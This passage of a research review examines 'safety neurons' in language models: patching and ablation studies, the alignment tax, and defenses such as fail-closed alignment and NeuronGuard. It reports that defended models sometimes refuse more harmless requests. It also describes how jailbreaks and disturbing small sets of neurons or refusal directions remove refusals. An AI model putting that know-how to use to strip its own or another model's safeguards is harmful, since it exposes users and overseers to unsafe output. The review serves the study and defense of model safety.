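It is much less clear what the neurons do. Researchers can convert a neuron's outgoing weights into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which shows which words the neuron directly promotes. In Llama 2, one top safety neuron promoted words related to food, another promoted conjunctions, and another promoted closing brackets. None of the patterns had an obvious connection with harm or refusal. The neurons may mostly affect later layers, which this method would not reveal, or they may matter only in combination.

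Research on the narrower problem of toxic language also suggests that safety training does more than switch off harmful neurons. In the 2024 paper *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, deactivated toxic neurons accounted for only 31.8% of the fall in toxicity. DPO also added signals that steered the output away from toxic language. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they identified which neurons affect safety but not how.

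### Shared neurons and the alignment tax

The change score works for any preference training, not only safety training. In the 2024 version, the team trained models separately on seven datasets of preferred and rejected answers: two about safety, two about helpfulness, two about reasoning and one about extracting information from text. They then ranked the neurons by change score for each dataset. The safety and helpfulness rankings were highly correlated, above 0.95 according to the summary of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. Both correlated much less with the rankings for reasoning and information extraction.

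Shared neurons alone do not explain the alignment tax, because two abilities can share neurons without conflict, and training for one might even help the other. So Chen and colleagues took the roughly 15,000 neurons that safety training and helpfulness training had in common in each model, and patched their activations from the helpfulness-trained model into the safety-trained model, and then the reverse. The table gives the resulting changes in cost and reward, as reported in the 2024 version of the paper. A higher cost means less safe answers, and a higher reward means more helpful ones.

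| Model | Activations copied from | Into | Change in cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness-trained | Safety-trained | +9.7 | +9.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | Safety-trained | Helpfulness-trained | −12.9 | −3.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Helpfulness-trained | Safety-trained | +7.4 | +7.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Safety-trained | Helpfulness-trained | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | Helpfulness-trained | Safety-trained | +2.8 | +2.1 |
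| Gemma 7B | Safety-trained | Helpfulness-trained | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In all three models, helpfulness activations made answers more helpful and less safe, and safety activations did the opposite. Chen and colleagues concluded that the alignment tax arises because safety and helpfulness need different activations from the same neurons. The 2025 figures differ somewhat but show the same pattern. For Llama 2, the summary of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* lists changes of 7.3 in cost and 7.97 in reward in one direction, and 10.1 in cost and 2.3 in reward in the other.

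In Mistral, safety activations lowered the cost by 11.9 points and the reward by only 1.1, while helpfulness activations raised the reward by 7.3 and the cost by 7.4. Cost and reward come from different scoring models, so their points are not equivalent. But the reward changes can be compared with each other, and they suggest that adding safety to a helpful model reduces its helpfulness much less than adding helpfulness to a safe model increases it.

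A bigger problem with reading this as an account of the alignment tax is that the team measured both safety and helpfulness on BeaverTails, whose questions are meant to bring out harmful answers. If someone asks how to hurt a person, the more helpful answer is often the more harmful one, so some conflict between the two is built into the test. The patching experiment did not measure whether a safer model may become worse at ordinary, harmless requests, which is what worries developers most about the tax.

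The overlap might also come from the data. The harmlessness and helpfulness sets used in the patching experiment are two halves of HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgments from the AI company Anthropic. Training on either half might change the same neurons because the two share a format and a style of conversation. The other datasets provide a partial check. The second helpfulness set, Stanford Human Preferences, draws on people's collective preferences among responses to questions on subjects from cooking to legal advice. The second safety set comes from RewardBench, a benchmark for models that score answers. The high correlations extend to these sets, so HH-RLHF cannot be the whole explanation. Gemma gave odd results on the RewardBench safety data, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples.

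Strongly active neurons may change more in general, which could also raise the correlations. But this should also raise the correlations for reasoning, which were much lower. The evidence for shared neurons is therefore fairly good, though the evidence for conflict within them is narrower because the patching used only the two halves of HH-RLHF.

### Newer evidence from reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for the same conflict in reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained 54 small reward models based on GPT-2 and SmolLM2 to prefer helpful answers, harmless answers or both. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they avoided methods that train only a small number of parameters, such as (IA)³.

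They selected the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on each type of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness sets had about 50% of their combined neurons in common, compared with 30% for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because some neurons are probably very active on almost any text and would appear in both sets even if they had nothing to do with either goal.

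Tanwar and Atanasova's interventions are more informative. In the models trained for both goals, disabling the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while disabling the neurons specific to one goal lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice the size of either goal-specific group, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

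They then patched the shared neurons with activations from the helpful model and, separately, from the harmless model. They scored each result +1 if the two patches moved performance in the same direction and −1 if in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.50, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. This agrees well with Chen and colleagues' finding. But on helpfulness tasks, the average was only −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, so the two patches did not consistently move performance in opposite directions there.

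The study extends the result to another kind of model and another way of choosing neurons. The doubt about the data remains, because Tanwar and Atanasova also trained on HH-RLHF. The study also provides little evidence about scale, because its models are smaller than those in the safety-neuron paper, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters. Today's leading chatbots are far more capable than any of these models.

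### Predicting harmful answers in advance

Chen and colleagues also tried to use safety neurons to stop a harmful answer before the model writes it. They recorded the neurons' activations at the last token of the prompt, let the model answer, and labeled the answer harmful if its cost score was above zero. They trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. In the 2024 version, a classifier trained on activations from 1,500 of Llama 2's safety neurons on BeaverTails prompts averaged 79.4% accuracy on four other benchmarks. The summary of *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* gives the 2025 figure as 76.2%.

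The safeguard blocks an answer whenever the classifier predicts harm. In 2024 this lowered the average harmfulness score of the remaining answers, even for models that already had safety training. But that average excludes blocked answers, so it doesn't show how often the safeguard blocks harmless requests, which could be often given the classifier's error rate of about one in five.

The detector is also poor evidence that safety neurons are special. In the 2024 version, 1,500 random neurons with the same spread over layers reached 78.8% and did slightly better than the safety neurons on three of the four benchmarks. With only 150 neurons, the safety neurons had a clearer lead, 77.8% to 75.0%. Almost any part of the network seems to contain information about whether an answer will be harmful, including neurons that have little influence on the answer.

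## Whether safety depends on few neurons, and whether that makes it fragile

Random neurons predict harmful answers almost as well as safety neurons do, so the case for safety neurons depends on the patching experiments. These show that patching about 5% of a model's neurons is enough to make it safer. They do not show that a safe model needs those neurons, or that its safety would collapse if something disturbed them.

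### Sufficiency and necessity

Suppose a model refuses whenever its neurons' pushes toward refusal add up to at least 10, and safety training raises the push from each of two groups, A and B, from 0 to 12. Copying A's activations into the untrained model makes it refuse, so A is sufficient. But disabling A in the trained model leaves B's push of 12, and the model still refuses, so A is not necessary. If training had changed only group A, the copying experiment would have given the same result, but disabling A would end the refusals. Patching activations from the trained model into the untrained one therefore cannot distinguish a robust model from a fragile one.

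Chen and colleagues mostly keep to the weaker claim. But after comparing safety neurons with random ones, they write that safety alignment "indeed relies on these sparse safety neurons", which is more than the experiment shows. There is some indirect support for this stronger claim. Patching blocks of lower-ranked neurons had much less effect, so there was probably no second group of the same size and strength among the feed-forward neurons. Many weaker neurons could still act together as a backup, though, and the experiment cannot reveal a backup in attention, which the team left untrained.

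They also warn that someone could make a model unsafe while preserving its safety neurons. If so, safety must depend on more than these neurons.

Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) draw the stronger conclusion from findings of this kind. In *NeuronGuard*, they argue that jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training, and attacks on a model's neurons both work because safety information sits in a small share of the neurons. Zhao and colleagues removed refusals in open models by disturbing very small sets of neurons, which supports the claim about fragility. But these are not the neurons Wang identified, and most of them are in a different part of the network.

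### Rival ways of locating safety

Zhao and colleagues count any single row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in attention as well as in the feed-forward network. They call it a safety neuron if switching it off changes the layer's output by more than a threshold for every harmful request in a collection. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 77% of the safety neurons were in attention, even though attention has fewer than half as many parameters as the feed-forward networks. The early layers mattered most, whereas Chen's neurons in Llama 2 are mostly in later layers.

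Zhao and colleagues suggest that attention dominates because spotting a threat requires understanding the request, whereas feed-forward networks mainly supply knowledge. This is plausible, but it is their interpretation of where the neurons were found, and they did not test it separately.

*From Detection to Refusal* divides the work between three kinds of component. Attention consists of many parallel units called heads, and some heads in the early and middle layers attend more to a word when it makes a request harmful. Feed-forward neurons, mostly further up, then strengthen and stabilize the signal. Other heads turn it into a refusal. To find the neurons, the researchers first computed a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's internal vectors while it refuses a harmful request and while it answers a nearly identical harmless one. They scored each neuron by

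push toward refusal = activation × (outgoing weights · refusal direction)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the products. If the outgoing weights are (2, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the product is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. With an activation of 1.5, the neuron's score is 3.

| Work | Units searched | What qualifies a neuron | Where the neurons mostly are |
|---|---|---|---|
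| Chen and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | Its activation changes most with safety training | Later layers in Llama 2 and Mistral, first and last layers in Gemma |
| Zhao and colleagues | Rows and columns of attention and feed-forward matrices | Removing it changes the layer's output on every harmful request | Attention, early layers |
| *From Detection to Refusal* | Feed-forward neurons, with attention heads scored separately | It pushes the token's vector toward refusal | Middle and later layers |

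These definitions can classify the same neuron differently. If a neuron pushed strongly toward refusal before safety training and pushes just as strongly afterward, its change score is zero, so Chen and colleagues would leave it out, while *From Detection to Refusal* would rank it high. A neuron that helps with grammar in every sentence could pass Zhao's test, because the test uses only harmful requests and ignores the direction in which the output changes. Zhao and colleagues guard against this by separately checking that their neurons matter little for general knowledge and arithmetic.

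The literature sometimes blurs these differences. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes Zhao's neurons as active for harmful requests and dormant for harmless ones, but Zhao's own definition does not involve harmless requests.

The three accounts may be less opposed than they look. Zhao's early attention neurons could do the detecting, and Chen's later feed-forward neurons could pass the signal on. This is a conjecture, and the models also differ. Chen and colleagues did their own safety training with a method that only rescales neurons, while Zhao and colleagues used finished chat models.

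*From Detection to Refusal* tests how much of the signal passes from the detection heads to the refusal heads. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differ only in whether one word is harmful, and swapped the detection heads' output between them. In five of six models, putting the harmless version into the harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' activity, and the opposite swap closed 39% to 71%. In Llama 3 the figures were only 0.7% and 18%. The pathway exists in most of the models, but a good deal of the signal reaches the refusal heads by other routes, which is some evidence against a single weak point.

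Findings also differ on whether languages share safety neurons. Zhao and colleagues compared English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese, and found that the safety neurons of any two languages usually overlapped by less than 30%. They concluded that each language has its own safety neurons. *Who Transfers Safety?* reports a very small set of neurons that regulates safety across languages. Both can be true, since an overlap of up to 30% could include a small set shared by all the languages.

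### The case against choosing neurons by ablation

The 2025 revision of Wang's paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also tested neurons chosen by two ablation-based methods, one of them Zhao's. According to the online summary, patching these neurons typically recovered somewhere between −10% and 30% of the safety gap, far less than patching Wang's neurons did.

The summary attributes the difference to the "Hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate when one part stops working. A neuron that matters a great deal can therefore appear unimportant in an ablation test. Patching avoids this problem by adding the trained behavior instead of removing anything.

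I find this only partly convincing. Zhao's score measures the change in the output of the neuron's own layer, so compensation in later layers can't cause it to miss a neuron. The more likely error is that the score includes neurons whose removal later layers would have compensated for.

The patching test also favors Wang's definition. Copying an activation does nothing if it was the same in both models, and the change score selects the neurons whose activations differ. A neuron that every refusal depends on would fail the test if safety training did not change it. Zhao's attention neurons would fail too, because Wang's safety training did not alter attention. Their low scores show that they do not carry what this particular training added, but a finished chat model may still depend on them.

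The Hydra effect, in which other parts of a network take over when one part is disabled, is also in tension with fragility. If other parts readily took over, disturbing a few neurons would not remove refusals. It has removed them in several models, so any backup those models had was too weak.

### Defenses that spread safety

If refusals fail because too little of the network produces them, training a model to refuse in several independent ways should help. Several groups tried this in 2026, and their results are evidence about what makes refusals fragile and how to make them more robust.

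Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, study directions instead of neurons. A direction is a pattern across all the numbers in a token's vector, like the refusal direction above. They found that current models represent refusal in several directions, but that losing one is often enough to stop a model from refusing. They call such models "fail-open", an engineering term, because the models comply when part of the safety mechanism breaks.

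Their remedy is to train the model over ten rounds. In each round, they find a new direction that the model's refusals depend on, block it along with those found earlier, and train the model to refuse anyway. They also train the model to stay close to its original behavior on harmless requests, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and six kinds of jailbreak, the average success rate of attacks fell to 1.6%, from about 28% when averaged across the undefended models. The models also refused more harmless prompts. On harmless prompts, including a set written to look dangerous, they complied 88.5% of the time, compared with about 95% before. Llama 2 did worst, complying with only 46% of the dangerous-looking prompts, down from 72%.

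The comparison with other defenses makes it less clear that spreading refusal caused the improvement. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to resist disturbances to its internal activations, doesn't deliberately build independent pathways. It still reduced the attack success rate to 2.1%, which was not significantly different from the 1.6% for Coalson and Hong's method. However, models trained with Coalson and Hong's method answered more harmless prompts, 88.5% against 77.6%.

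A more direct test compares their method with a version that blocks only the latest direction in each round, so the model can still use earlier ones. Both versions learned several directions that could trigger refusal. When the researchers blocked all ten in Llama 3 8B, harmful answers rose to only 1% with the full method but to 97% with the other version. Several refusal directions therefore protect a model only if they work independently. Jailbreaks weakened the first five directions by different amounts, but none suppressed all five. The other five were hardly active on harmful prompts, so part of what keeps these models safe remains unexplained.

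NeuronGuard applies the same idea to neurons while a developer adapts a model to a new task. At intervals during training, Gao and colleagues fit a simple classifier in each layer to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and take the neurons with the largest weights as the current safety neurons. They switch these off and train the model to refuse without them. As other neurons take over, the next classifier identifies those, and they are switched off in turn. Gao and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks fell to near zero across three language models and six kinds of attack, including attacks by people who knew about the defense.

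The choice of neurons is a weak point. The classifier picks neurons that predict harm, but even random neurons do this fairly well, so many of those it picks may have little to do with refusing. Switching off a changing set may make up for this by covering more of the network. But the method also includes ordinary refusal training, so a low attack success rate does not by itself prove that spreading the safety signal was responsible. Gao and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee of lower attack success, but it assumes that the classifiers find enough of the true safety neurons.

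*From Detection to Refusal* takes the opposite approach and strengthens the components already in use. The researchers multiplied the outgoing weights of the most important heads, and in some models those of the neurons, by a fixed factor. Against attacks optimized for each edited model, the average share of safe answers rose from 43% to about 70%. However, five of the six models also refused more harmless but sensitive requests. Mistral's refusal rate on these requests rose from 31.6% to 48.3%. Some of the added safety is probably just a greater tendency to refuse.

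The effects of strengthening different components were not additive. In Qwen2.5, strengthening the neurons alone raised the share of safe answers under one attack from 27% to 88%, far more than strengthening either kind of head alone. In Llama 3, strengthening the neurons along with the heads made the model less safe than strengthening the heads alone, even on plain harmful requests.

### Concentrated or entangled

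These defenses deal with deliberate attacks, but ordinary further training can also weaken safety. Safety may depend on a concentrated mechanism that the new training happens to alter, or it may be fragile because it shares mechanisms with everything else the model does.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* (2025) supports the second explanation. A subspace here is a set of directions in a model's weights or activations. If safety had its own subspace, developers could protect it and let the rest of the model change. In five open models, the researchers found no subspace that selectively governs safety. Subspaces that amplified safe behavior also amplified unsafe behavior, and harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations.

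This is consistent with Wang's results, because a safety neuron can also serve other functions. Chen and colleagues found that safety and helpfulness training change largely the same neurons. But it is evidence against the hope that a small group of neurons forms a separate safety module that developers could freeze and then leave alone.

Zhao and colleagues suspected that ordinary training damages safety because some safety neurons are also "foundation neurons", which the model uses for general tasks. To test this, they gave two chat models extra safety training that changed only the safety neurons outside this overlap, and then trained the models on school mathematics problems. Llama 2 afterward gave harmful answers to 26% of harmful requests, compared with 41% without this precaution. Mistral did so for 41%, compared with 79%. The overlap therefore seems to explain a good part of the damage.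 But a model that answers 41% of harmful requests is still not safe, so either the method missed much of the overlap or separating the neurons is not enough.

Gao and colleagues observed the conflict while training a Llama model to classify film reviews. The changes that would have improved classification often worked against those that would have improved safety. Film reviews have no obvious connection to dangerous requests, so this result makes it more believable that safety is entangled with other abilities.

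A model that stops behaving safely may still contain its safety mechanisms. Yisen Wang (2025) of Peking University, who is not Xiaozhi Wang, studied models that had become less safe after further training, mainly in reasoning. In *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, he reported that removing neurons related to reasoning sharply reduced harmful answers, while removing random neurons had no effect. He concluded that the new training had masked the safety mechanisms with stronger functions rather than erasing them. A small amount of retraining on harmful requests restored safe behavior and left the reasoning intact.

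If he is right, safe behavior is both easy to lose and fairly easy to restore. His experiment also makes ablation studies harder to interpret, because removing a neuron can make a model safer if that neuron was masking the safety signal.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

Whether safety looks concentrated depends partly on the unit of analysis. A single neuron may be involved in several concepts, and a concept may be spread across many neurons, so some researchers prefer to study directions in activation space or to use sparse autoencoders.

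Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 feed-forward neurons, all of which can add to a token vector of 4,096 numbers. Thousands of neurons can therefore each contribute a little to a single direction in that vector. Coalson and Hong found that refusal often fails when one direction is lost. This is compatible with safety being spread over a large part of the network, so it does not confirm that safety depends on a few neurons.

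Another reason to describe safety with directions is that the individual neurons are hard to interpret. Chen's top safety neurons promoted closing brackets and words about food. This makes little sense when each neuron is considered alone, but it might make sense if many such neurons jointly push the vector toward refusal.

Other researchers defend single neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues claim that a circuit, the set of connected parts that carries out a computation, needs only a few neurons, without an autoencoder to separate the concepts first. Measurements by Tigges and colleagues also favor neurons.

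A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised a good objection to evidence of this sort. The post *do we need sparsity afterall* ranks each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between two similar prompts by the output's sensitivity to it, and finds a small group with a large influence on a model's next word. The commenter replied that this was unsurprising, because sorting even random neurons by influence would put a few influential ones at the top. The post's author answered that including the difference between prompts seems to filter out neurons that are influential regardless of context.

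A version of the objection applies to safety neurons, because Chen and colleagues pick the neurons whose activations differ most between two models and then copy those same differences across. The top 5% are bound to account for more than 5% of the total change. Random neurons are an easy baseline to beat, since most of them hardly changed and copying them transfers little. But copying the top 5% gives an average recovery of 83%, which is far more than the selection alone guarantees.

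Xiaozhi Wang does not seem committed to single neurons as the only unit. His homepage also announces OpenSAE, a toolkit for sparse autoencoders.
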